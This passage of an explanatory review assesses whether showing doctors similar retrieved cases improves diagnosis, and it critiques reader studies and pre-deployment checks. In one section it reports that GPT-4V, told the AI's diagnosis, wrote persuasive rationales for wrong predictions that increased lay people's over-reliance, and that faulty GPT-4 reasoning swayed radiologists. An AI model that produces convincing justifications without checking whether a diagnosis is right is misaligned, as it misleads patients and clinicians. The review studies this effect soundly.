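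Further training can reduce the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this fine-tuning raised PathoROB's version of the robustness index for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. On one of the benchmark's collections, however, the share of neighbours with the right tissue class fell for every model. For soft tissue tumours, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* describes several foundation models as encouragingly robust to changes in stain and scanner, particularly after training that included a few slides with varied stains. Those experiments tested the models' predictions, though, and a model can predict well while still retrieving poor neighbours.

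To spot the problem in a list of neighbours, a reader needs to know where each case came from. Suppose a patient with a harmless mole visits clinic A, which supplied 20% of the reference set, and the search returns these cases:

| Stored case | Diagnosis | Clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | melanoma | A |
| 2 | melanoma | A |
| 3 | nevus | A |
| 4 | melanoma | A |
| 5 | nevus | B |

If the clinic had no influence, the chance that four or more of the five retrieved cases came from clinic A would be about 0.7%. That is suspicious, but clinic A may be a specialist centre that supplied most of the melanomas in the set. In that case, even a search that responds only to the lesion would often return cases from A.

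To find out, the tester can exclude clinic A's cases and search again. If the next five cases are mostly nevi, the camera or lighting at clinic A may have linked the patient to the melanomas. One patient isn't enough to establish this, so the tester should repeat the search for many patients whose diagnoses are known.

### Where the stored diagnoses come from

The best reference diagnoses come from tests independent of the image. Spada and colleagues list tissue examination, microbiology and genetic testing, supported by documented follow-up. Large image collections often rely on weaker evidence. Silva and colleagues, for example, used chest X-rays with labels derived from the free text of radiology reports. Their main radiologist marked possible pneumonia on some X-rays labelled as having none, and thought a chest X-ray couldn't settle that diagnosis anyway.

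Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues checked the labels of several public chest X-ray collections. One radiologist agreed with the label on 74.4% of 480 images, with agreement ranging from 63.4% to 86.3% across collections. A second radiologist agreed with the label on 66.0% of 150 other images. The two radiologists agreed with each other on only 74% of the images that both read, so a disagreement with the label isn't necessarily a label error. These results also mean that a doctor shouldn't treat such a label as a confirmed diagnosis.

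Even a fairly low error rate affects many displays. If 10% of the labels in a reference set are wrong and the errors are independent, a display of five cases has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one wrong label. The errors affect the majority vote much less. If all five neighbours are melanomas, the chance that three or more are mislabelled is only 0.9%.

Unfortunately, label errors are often related. If a pathologist mistook one unusual kind of mole for melanoma, the same mistake probably affected others like it. Those moles will also be close together in the embedding, so a patient with such a mole may get five wrong labels that agree. And because stored cases stay in the set, they can mislead doctors about every similar patient until someone corrects them. (Finding the outputs they have already affected requires an audit record.)

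Some systems create this problem by storing their own predictions as labels. *Towards Scalable Diagnostic-Driven Whole-Slide Image Retrieval for Pathology Archives* (Liu, Wally and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR-WSI, which searches collections of microscope slides. Its classifier predicts a diagnosis for each slide, and the system stores the slide with that prediction as its label. After every search, it adds the new slide in the same way. In normal use it is also a label-matched lookup. If five labels on its screen agreed, all five would be predictions by the same classifier.

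One experiment gives an idea of how often these labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues gave the system the true diagnosis of each test slide, one of seven categories of breast tissue, and had it retrieve only stored slides with that label. The top-ranked slide actually had that diagnosis only 56% of the time. If the stored labels were all correct, nearly every retrieved slide would have had it.

These errors don't affect later predictions, because the classifier doesn't use the stored slides. Adding new slides improved the search, raising the average share of retrieved slides with the right diagnosis from 44.0% to 46.4%. A developer who monitored only that average would miss the labeling errors. The obvious remedy is to store the pathologist's final diagnosis and to leave a slide out of the reference set until it has one.

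### Patients with few similar cases in the set

Suppose a reference set has only two cases of a rare disease and the search always returns five cases. At least three of the five must have a different diagnosis, however good the embedding is. The rare disease can then get at most 2/5 of an unweighted vote, so it cannot win a majority. In general, if the search returns k cases and the set has only m cases of a disease, with m smaller than k, at least k − m of the returned cases must have a different diagnosis.

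Giving closer cases more weight can help. If the two rare cases are at a distance of 0.1 and the other three at 0.5, weighting each case by 1 divided by its distance gives the rare disease 20/26 of the vote, or 0.77. But this only works if both rare cases are very close to the patient's, and rare diseases can vary in appearance as much as common ones. So if a rare disease doesn't appear on the screen, a doctor would be wrong to treat that as evidence against it.

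Finer diagnostic categories are harder to cover because they divide the same cases into smaller groups. When Liu and colleagues tested CLEAR-WSI on the same 87 breast slides, 71.0% of its top five results had the right diagnosis with three broad categories, and 46.8% with seven. In *Zero-Shot Whole Slide Image Retrieval in Histopathology Using Embeddings of Foundation Models*, Alfasly, Alabtah and colleagues (2024) searched slides from 117 cancer subtypes and took the majority diagnosis of the top five. Their F1 score, which falls with both missed and false diagnoses, was 40% to 42% with foundation models, averaged with equal weight for each subtype.

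Skin tone creates a similar difficulty even for common diseases. Suppose a reference set has 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are on dark skin, and only two of those 50 are melanomas. If a patient with dark skin has a melanoma, a search that responds strongly to skin colour will mostly return harmless lesions on dark skin. A search that ignores skin colour may return melanomas on light skin. These would have the right label but can look quite different from the patient's lesion, so the doctor might reject a correct prediction.

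### Checks to run before use

A hospital can test for most of these problems with its own patients whose diagnoses are known. The basic measure is precision among the top k, which is the share of the k retrieved cases that have the patient's true diagnosis. Three precautions make it more informative:

- Remove other images of the test patients from the reference set, since finding someone's own earlier scan is too easy.
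- Turn off any filter by predicted label. With the filter on, precision mostly measures how often the classifier is right.
- Compare the result with random retrieval. If 80% of the stored cases are nevi, random cases have a precision of 80% for patients with a nevus.

The hospital should then calculate precision separately for each disease and each group of patients, because an average can hide a serious failure. If precision is 80% for most patients but 40% for a group that makes up 5% of them, the average is still 78%. Precision is harder to interpret for small groups. Choe and colleagues searched with scans from 50 patients, only five of them women, which is too few to show whether the system works as well for women. And if a tester removes one of the two rare cases from the set to use as a test patient, only one is left to find, so even a perfect search has a precision of 20%.

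To check neighbour purity by hospital, the tester measures what share of the neighbours come from the patient's own hospital, especially among neighbours with the wrong diagnosis. The tester compares this with the hospital's share of stored cases with the same diagnoses, then excludes that hospital's cases and measures precision again. A drop from 80% to 50%, for example, would suggest that the search had relied heavily on features specific to the hospital, or that the other hospitals had too few suitable cases. Either way, the system isn't ready for patients from a hospital outside the reference set.

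The last check is for patients who have no good match. The system should have a distance limit beyond which it shows no cases. A limit from another system is of little use because distances depend on the embedding. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran an older slide search tool, RetCCL, with its default cosine similarity limit of 0.7. In Tschandl and colleagues' collections of skin images, even pairs with the same diagnosis had an average cosine similarity below 0.7.

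Developers can set the limit by measuring how precision changes with distance. Here are invented results for 1,000 test patients:

| Distance to the nearest case | Patients | Precision among the top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 85% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 300 | 65% |
| Above 0.4 | 100 | 30% |

With a distance limit of 0.4, the system would show cases for 900 of the 1,000 patients, and precision for those 900 would be 78%, compared with 74% for all patients. The tester should also check who the other 100 are. If 30 of them have dark skin, and only 50 of the 1,000 patients do, the system would show no cases for most patients with dark skin. That is better than showing poor matches, but the real solution is to add suitable cases. A distance limit also can't exclude cases that are close because their images came from the same scanner as the patient's.

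These checks apply to one embedding and one reference set, so the hospital has to repeat them when either changes. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that when two public models each retrieved the ten nearest neighbours of a chest X-ray, the two lists had, on average, fewer than one case in common. The same was true of small models that were trained on diagnostic labels and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. An update that leaves a classifier's accuracy unchanged can therefore replace almost every case the doctor sees.

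## Whether searching for similar cases improves diagnosis

Retrieved cases could help a doctor even if they explain nothing about a model. Researchers have tested this with tools that search for similar cases but don't give a diagnosis. Since these tools show no prediction, more accurate diagnoses in these tests are evidence that the cases, or the material attached to them, inform the doctor.

Most of these reader studies report better diagnoses with the tool. The gains range from zero to 55 percentage points, and the studies with the largest gains make it hard to tell what caused the improvement.

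### Tests that left the usual references available

Radiologists who are unsure of a diagnosis already look things up on sites such as Google and Radiopaedia, a free website of radiology cases. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding a search tool to these resources helps. The study used MRI scans of masses in the eye and eye socket, which are rare enough that 28 of the 36 participating radiologists had little or no experience with them.

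The tool compares a slice of a scan with a collection of confirmed cases and lists diseases in order of similarity, with example images. Each radiologist diagnosed eight scans, four with the tool and four without, and could use the usual references for all eight. Half of the radiologists had the tool for the first four scans and half for the last four. Each of the 48 scans went to six radiologists, three of whom had the tool. A specialist who didn't know which diagnoses were made with the tool counted a diagnosis as correct if it would have led to the right treatment.

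The radiologists were right in 73.6% of readings with the tool and 63.2% without it. The p-value was 0.049, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Time per case was nearly the same, at 257 and 260 seconds. The share of readings with sufficient or high confidence rose from 73.6% to 77.8%, a smaller increase than in accuracy. This is reassuring, because a tool that only made radiologists surer of their answers would raise confidence more than accuracy.

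Rumberger and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, which groups the readings by what the radiologists actually used:

| References used | Accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual references only | 55.9% | 334 s |
| Search tool only | 70.6% | 236 s |
| Both | 83.3% | 396 s |

These differences are larger but less trustworthy, because the radiologists chose when to look something up. Without the tool, they looked nothing up in 43 of 144 readings, generally because they recognised the disease at once. With the tool, that number was only 11. So about 32 easier readings seem to have moved into the groups that used the tool.

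The paper's figures imply that radiologists were right about 80% of the time when they used no reference. Adding 32 such readings to the 101 in which they used the usual references would raise accuracy from about 56% to 62%, even if the tool had no effect. The same objection applies to the 29% time saving, which disappears when all readings are included.

The same problem affects an earlier result on lung disease. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022), eight radiologists each read 27 chest CT scans without a search tool and, 9 to 15 months later, 27 different scans with it. They could use any other references both times. The abstract gives overall accuracy as 34.7% without the tool and 42.2% with it (p = 0.083). But according to the paper's table, these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist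 looked something up, 95 without the tool and 154 with it. Over all 430 readings, accuracy was 44.9% without the tool and 46.7% with it, a difference of three correct diagnoses.

The result for time is stronger. Röhrich and colleagues estimated that the tool cut reading time by 31.3%, after adjusting for the reader and for whether the reader looked something up. The estimated saving was 110 seconds per case when radiologists looked something up and 39 seconds when they didn't. The tool can't have helped directly in readings where nobody used it, so practice or an easier mix of scans probably explains part of the reduction. The paper reports no confidence ratings.

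### Three tests of the same lung tool

Three studies tested versions of Similar Patient Search, a Siemens Healthineers tool for chest CT. The radiologist outlines an abnormal area, and the software lists diseases whose stored images look most similar. It also provides textbook material on each disease, including typical signs, alternative diagnoses and common pitfalls. (It was already on sale in 2021, although Spada and colleagues found no commercial system of this kind.)

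*Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues, 2021) tested similar-case search with students and residents. *AI co-pilot* (Haubold, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) tested it with residents. In each row below, the same people read the same scans first without the search tool and then with it.

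| Study | Readers | Scans | Correct without the tool | Correct with it | Other references in the first round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | 50 | 30.0% | 85.3% | None |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | 50 | 60.7% | 93.3% | None |
| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | 50 | 18.4% | 33.6% | None |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | 14 | 35.7% | 46.4% | Any |

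The gain was smallest where the residents could already look things up. With so few readers, this proves little, but we would expect this pattern if part of the gain comes from having any reference at all. Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether the tool helps more than "some well-written books".

Pogarell and colleagues also gave the tool other advantages. They chose patients whose diseases were in its collection, and they let readers filter the diseases by features such as smoking or infection only in the second round. They did not measure how long readers took. In Haubold and colleagues' study, the tool added 22% to the time per case overall, but only 7% in the second half of the cases, once the residents had got used to it. Neither paper reports readers' confidence.

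Böttcher and colleagues did measure confidence, in patients with suspected interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame and scar the lungs. They divided 28 scans into two sets, and the two residents read each set twice:

| Session | Set | Tool | Correct | High confidence | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | Not allowed | 10 of 28 | 9 of 28 | 166 s |
| B | 2 | Optional | 15 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 159 s |
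| C | 1 | Required | 13 of 28 | 9 of 28 | 145 s |
| D | 2 | Optional | 15 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 102.5 s |

According to the abstract, accuracy was 35.7% without the tool and 53.6% with it. These figures come from sessions A and D, which used different patients. Nobody read session D's scans (set 2) without the tool, so accuracy may have been higher because those scans were easier. For the same patients, correct diagnoses rose from 10 to 13 with the tool, and all three additional correct diagnoses came from one resident. High-confidence ratings stayed at 9, although low-confidence ratings fell from 13 to 8.

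Readers were less confident when the tool was required than when it was optional. Böttcher and colleagues suggest that required use lowers confidence by showing readers results that contradict their diagnosis. This is plausible, and readers should be less confident in a wrong diagnosis. But the required and optional sessions used different scans, so harder scans in the required sessions could explain the difference equally well.

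The residents used the tool in 61 readings and judged its results relevant in 32, meaning that the results helped them decide or made them more confident. An expert who read all 28 scans with the tool judged the results relevant for 27. Böttcher and colleagues think less experienced radiologists may find the results harder to interpret.

The expert's ratings also look generous. Four of the 28 scans were normal, and the tool's collection contains no normal lungs, so the expert must have called the results relevant for at least three normal scans. The top result shared a visible pattern with the outlined area in only 16 of the 24 abnormal scans. The expert never read the scans without the tool, so we can't tell from this study whether the results the expert called relevant led to better diagnoses.

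### Images, labels and attached text

When a tool shows similar images, their diagnoses and a page of teaching text, any of the three could explain an improvement in diagnosis. The text probably explains the improvement in Röhrich and colleagues' study. The stored scans had labels for 19 visible patterns, such as honeycombing, but no diagnoses, so they could help a radiologist recognise a pattern but couldn't show which disease earlier patients with that pattern had. The tool instead listed diseases that can cause each pattern and linked to their Radiopaedia pages.

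*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) tested image retrieval without text. Nine doctors, eight of them residents, each diagnosed 100 photographs of skin lesions. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same photographs again, this time with the six most similar stored images, each labelled with its diagnosis. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and confidence rose from 3.11 to 3.86 out of 5. The paper doesn't report how long the doctors took.

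So a large gain is possible without teaching text, but the doctors may have got it from the labels on the six retrieved cases rather than by comparing images. Choosing the most common label among the six would have been right 89.2% of the time, and only two of the nine doctors did better. The tool didn't give a diagnosis, but showing six cases with the same label comes close to giving one. The doctors changed 224 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 20 right diagnoses to wrong ones, and 12 of those 20 new errors matched the majority label.

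The doctors must have got better at telling melanomas from harmless moles with the tool, whether from the images or from the labels. They mistook 65 moles for melanomas, down from 144 without it, and missed 14 of 64 melanomas, down from 21. The labels may also have reminded them how common moles were, since moles made up nearly 80% of the photographs. But a reminder alone would have made them less willing to diagnose melanoma, and so should have made them miss more real ones.

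*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and others, 2020) reports a much larger experiment on the same seven categories of skin lesion, with 302 participants from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Seeing similar images with known diagnoses did not improve their accuracy, but seeing probabilities from the same neural network did. Participants spent 16.5 seconds on a lesion with the similar images and 5.6 seconds without support, and they enlarged fewer of the images over time.

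It isn't clear why the two skin studies disagree. Gassner and colleagues note that their search was more accurate than the other study's, though the two were tested on different photographs. Nine volunteers from one clinic may also have studied the images more carefully than hundreds of online participants. The 2020 result shows that doctors don't automatically benefit from seeing similar cases.

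The labels on retrieved cases can also reveal which diagnoses are possible. In *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (2022), Choe, Hwang and colleagues had eight readers diagnose 80 chest CT scans, then diagnose them again two weeks later, with each shown alongside the three most similar scans and their diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%. Every patient had one of the same four diseases, so a reader who noticed that the labels named no others could rule out the rest.

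AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy* reproduces an example in which four of eight readers first gave a wrong diagnosis. Their answers included smoking-related lung disease, which was not one of the four diseases in the study. All four of these readers gave the right answer after seeing three cases with the correct label. Three of the four readers who were right from the start became more confident.

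Agreement between the readers also rose, from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.47. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because seeing the same three labels would make them agree more even if the labels were wrong.

### Repeated readings and difficult cases

Most of these studies tested the tool second, so its measured benefit includes anything the readers learned in between. In sessions B and D of Böttcher and colleagues' study, the residents read the same scans twice, with the tool available both times. Median time fell from 159 to 102.5 seconds, while the number of correct diagnoses stayed at 15. Repetition can evidently make readers much faster without making them more accurate, at least if nobody tells them the answers.

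Haubold and colleagues checked for learning directly. A year after the round with the tool, three residents read the scans again without it, and their scores did not rise significantly. When they reread the scans with the tool later that day, their scores rose significantly. This is fairly good evidence that the tool, including its text, was helping, though the residents were also seeing each scan for the second time that day.

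In the newest study, *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), four pathologists read 50 microscope slides and, a month later, read them again with five similar slides for each. The order was fixed, as is usual in these studies. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 81% in grading liver cancer and from 85% to 91% in finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The study did not measure how long the readings took.

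Confidence rose for every pathologist on both tasks, including one whose accuracy on the lymph nodes fell from 92% to 88%. That drop is one slide out of 25, but the pathologist could not tell from the rise in confidence whether accuracy had improved.

The larger gain in grading may partly reflect a local convention. Pathologists can differ on where one grade ends and the next begins, and the liver slides all came from one hospital. If the similar slides also came from that hospital, as they did in the paper's retrieval tests, they would have shown the readers where its pathologists set the boundary. That would help readers match the hospital's grades but might not help elsewhere.

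Difficult cases leave more room for improvement, so a gain on a test set full of them overstates the effect on ordinary work. If a tool raises accuracy by 10 points on difficult scans only, and one scan in 20 is difficult, overall accuracy rises by half a point. A test also favours the tool if the tool's collection covers every disease in the test. In the eye study, the tool's training data included all the diseases tested.

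Even with this advantage, average accuracy in the eye study fell for 9 of the 48 scans and rose for 21. For three scans, two of three radiologists were right without the tool and none of three were right with it. This could be chance, since a scan that radiologists get right half the time would show such a drop about one time in 20. Rumberger and colleagues did not evaluate whether confusing or irrelevant search results misled anyone.

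Of these results, the 10-point gain in the eye study is probably the best estimate of what a search tool adds to the references doctors already use, because no radiologist saw the same patient twice and the order of the conditions varied. But a hospital can't assume the same gain if it adds similar cases to a classifier's prediction. The radiologists in the eye study used the cases to work out a diagnosis, whereas a doctor who has already read "melanoma, 0.8" would use them to decide whether to accept that diagnosis. The information in the cases' labels may also account for much of the gain in Gassner and colleagues' study, and the doctor would lose that information if the software retrieved only melanomas.

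## Similar cases compared with heat maps, written explanations and a bare prediction

Similar cases shown alongside a predicted diagnosis can help a doctor accept the right predictions or reject the wrong ones. The best test therefore measures doctors' accuracy separately when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and compares both results with those of a control group that sees only the prediction. Without that control group, researchers would credit the similar cases with improvements that the prediction alone would have produced.

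Two displays can raise overall accuracy equally even when one is riskier. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 lesions. With one display, doctors' accuracy rises by 10 points on those 80 lesions and falls by 20 points on the other 20, so they gain eight correct diagnoses and lose four. With a second display, accuracy rises by 6 points on the 80 and falls by 4 points on the 20. Both displays raise overall accuracy by 4 points, but the first causes five times as many new errors. If the AI were right about only 60 of the lesions, the first display would lower overall accuracy by 2 points, while the second would still raise it by 2.

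Many reader studies can't be used to measure what similar cases add to a prediction because they never showed the two together. In the 2020 skin cancer experiment, for example, readers saw similar images instead of the network's probabilities.

In the experiments with a prediction-only control, adding similar cases made no statistically significant difference to accuracy for lay people or doctors. None of these experiments was large enough to rule out a modest benefit.

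### How lay people used each display

The largest of these experiments, by Xu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In its first part, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus. Each person saw 12 photographs, 10 of which the AI classified correctly.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of four displays. The simplest showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. Each of the others added either a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images, or a written explanation by the vision-language model GPT-4V. Two of the similar images matched the patient's skin tone and one did not. All three had the predicted diagnosis, so their agreement with the prediction was not evidence that it was right.

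The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, from people's unaided answers.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that raised accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. This pattern is consistent with the explanations making people follow the AI more often without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose mainly because the AI was right five times out of six. If people had followed an AI with 60% accuracy just as readily, all four displays would have lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

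The differences between similar images and the bare prediction were not significant. Overall, people did 1.5 points better with similar images (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 5.0). Only written explanations differed significantly from the bare prediction, and only on one measure. With them, the gap between people's results when the AI was right and when it was wrong was 11.3 points wider (p = 0.032). The larger gain when the AI was right and the larger loss when it was wrong could each be due to chance.

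The figures in the table also presumably come from only half of the 623 participants, or about 78 people per display. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start, so they never gave an unaided answer to compare with.

With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles (nevi) but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain that was not significant. A tool like this could save people unnecessary worry, but there is little sign that it would help them find more cancers.

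Written explanations were probably so persuasive because the researchers told GPT-4V which diagnosis the AI had made and asked it to give the reasons, without asking whether the diagnosis was right. When the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V pointed to the mole's asymmetry, colour and border. Someone who had just learned that melanomas are often asymmetrical would find this convincing.

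Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was of low quality, people still gained about 9 points more from written explanations than from similar images, a significant difference. People with little medical knowledge evidently had trouble judging whether the text fitted the photograph.

Xu and colleagues suggest showing the public similar images instead of written explanations, because comparing images takes effort and so encourages people to think. This is plausible, but their results support it only weakly. When the AI was wrong, people lost 4.1 fewer points with similar images than with written explanations, a difference that was not significant, and 2.4 more points than with the bare prediction. A designer mainly worried about wrong predictions would have no reason to add the images.

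The detailed figures come from the team's 2025 preprint. The published version seems to agree on the main results. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, puts the effects of written explanations at about 13% and 21%.

### What similar cases add for doctors

In the second, much harder part of the experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 conditions. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time.

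The prediction alone helped them most, raising accuracy by 25.8 points. The gain was 21.6 points with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's account of the published version, also reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and gained least from written explanations.

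None of these differences was significant. The gain with similar images was about 5 points smaller than with the bare prediction, but the confidence interval runs from 18 points smaller to 8 points larger. The order also changed when the researchers counted an answer as correct if any of the three diagnoses was right. Heat maps then had the largest gain, at 48.8 points, followed by the bare prediction at 45.0, similar images at 43.8 and written explanations at 36.9.

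Solomon and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. In their experiment, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options. Each physician viewed three X-rays with each of four displays, one of which showed labelled examples of the condition the AI predicted. The researchers selected the X-rays so that the AI diagnosed two thirds of them correctly.

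| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Prediction alone | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| With heat map | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| With labelled examples | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Across all cases, physicians' accuracy was about 55% with the labelled examples, 52% with either the heat map or the prediction alone, and 38% without the AI. So the prediction accounts for about 14 points of the improvement and the examples for about 3. The paper gives the highest "overall accuracy" as 70%, achieved with the examples, but this matches the figure for only the two thirds of cases where the AI was right.

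The effect of the AI being right or wrong did not differ significantly between the displays. Physicians used each display for about 138 readings in which the AI was right, so the 5-point advantage of labelled examples amounts to about seven readings. Researchers would need about 1,400 such readings per display, ten times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. This experiment would therefore probably have missed a 5-point improvement, even though one that large would be well worth having.

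Solomon and colleagues put more weight on cases where physicians had little confidence in their answers. In this group, accuracy was about 30% with labelled examples, 15% with the prediction alone and 10% with heat maps. But the physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display could affect which answers fell into this group. If the examples made some physicians less sure of correct answers, accuracy in the low-confidence group would rise even though no diagnoses had improved. It would be fairer to compare the displays on cases that other physicians had already found difficult.

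In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of a prototype network. They adapted ProtoPNet to estimate gestational age from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar first estimated the age from 65 images alone. They repeated the task at least a day later with the model's estimate, and again after at least another day with both the estimate and the model's prototypes.

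Participants' average error fell significantly, from 23.5 days to 15.7, when they saw the model's estimate. The further drop to 14.3 days with the prototypes was not significant (p = 0.6). The paper compares the stages as if different people had taken part in each. Comparing each person with themselves is more sensitive but doesn't change the conclusion. The average improvement from the prototypes was 1.4 days, with a standard error of about 1.4 days. Some of that improvement may be due to practice, since this was the third time everyone had done the task.

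Individual results varied widely around the average. With the prototypes, six of the ten participants improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, two of them by more than 4 days. One participant's estimates fell within the model's range 49% of the time without the prototypes and 98% with them. For another, the figure dropped from 97% to 69%.

Some participants who disliked the prototypes may have had good reason. One complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Wolf and colleagues showed that ProtoPNet's highlights can fall on a part of the image that had no effect on the score. Participants also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart, so nobody is an expert at doing it by eye.

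The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, much lower than that of the clinicians who used it. When a model is this much more accurate than its users, an explanation could reduce errors simply by persuading them to accept its estimate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured appropriate reliance, which means moving towards the model's estimate when it is better than one's own first estimate, and not doing so when it is worse. The rate of appropriate reliance rose only from 65.8% to 69.2% with the prototypes, which was not a significant increase.

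### Whether doctors resist wrong predictions

Wrong predictions changed the accuracy of the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment by at most about 2 points, whichever display they saw. The paper concludes that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes, and both universities' accounts present this as a main finding.

This conclusion seems too strong, because the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. They saw a wrong prediction in about 380 readings. If their unaided accuracy on these was the usual 11.5%, a wrong prediction could have turned only about 44 correct answers into wrong ones. In nearly all the other readings, replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would not have changed their score. A patient might still be worse off, for example if the physician would otherwise have referred them to a dermatologist but the AI's diagnosis made this seem unnecessary.

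The experiment also measured the share of "deferential" participants, who gave right answers only when the AI was right. But a physician who ignored the AI completely would have had about a 78% chance (0.885²) of being wrong on the two cases where the AI was wrong. Most physicians who ignored the AI could therefore have counted as deferential, as long as they got at least one other case right. The measure works better for lay people, whose unaided accuracy was about 70%, because a lay person who ignored the AI would have had only a 9% chance of getting both cases wrong.

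A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative, because the measure has the same flaw for both groups. After adjustment for experience and other differences, the students were 6.7 points more likely than the physicians to be deferential, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.037). This fits the idea that experience helps doctors resist wrong predictions, but it doesn't show how well they resist them.

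In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, physicians without AI were right 24% of the time on the X-rays that the AI got wrong, so wrong predictions had somewhat more room to lower accuracy. Physicians who saw the wrong predictions were right 25% to 27% of the time, which shows no sign of harm. Accuracy was lower on these X-rays than on the others even without the AI, so they were probably just harder, though the paper takes the lower accuracy partly as evidence that physicians trust the AI too much. Each figure is uncertain by around 15 percentage points in either direction.

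Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the participant or the AI answers first. Half of the participants diagnosed each image alone and then saw the AI's answer. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start and then reconsidered their diagnosis with it hidden. The two groups' final accuracy differed by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

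Seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, although the difference was not significant for any display. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance to errors. But there were only about 19 physicians for each combination of display and order, so 19 points is a difference of about four people. The measure also works poorly for physicians. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first is still a sensible precaution, but this experiment is not strong evidence that it prevents errors.

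### Written explanations that lead to better diagnoses

Written explanations did worst for the primary care physicians, but another experiment found that one kind helped radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists in the United States diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other three received different kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model:

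- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only the diagnosis (p = 0.040). The list of five raised accuracy by 2.5 points over no AI, which was not statistically significant.

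Part of the advantage came from better predictions. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That one additional case could account for several of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage. But when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect.

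Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors. They measured this by how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, which is a better test than accuracy alone because it works even when unaided accuracy is low.

| Output | Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
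| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis alone | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

The radiologists accepted far fewer errors with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five, but they accepted wrong diagnoses just as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. Those last two formats differed most in the middle column, where the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong. Radiologists who saw the faulty reasoning were more likely to accept the diagnosis than those who saw only the diagnosis. This looks more like persuasion than checking, although it improved their accuracy because the diagnosis was right.

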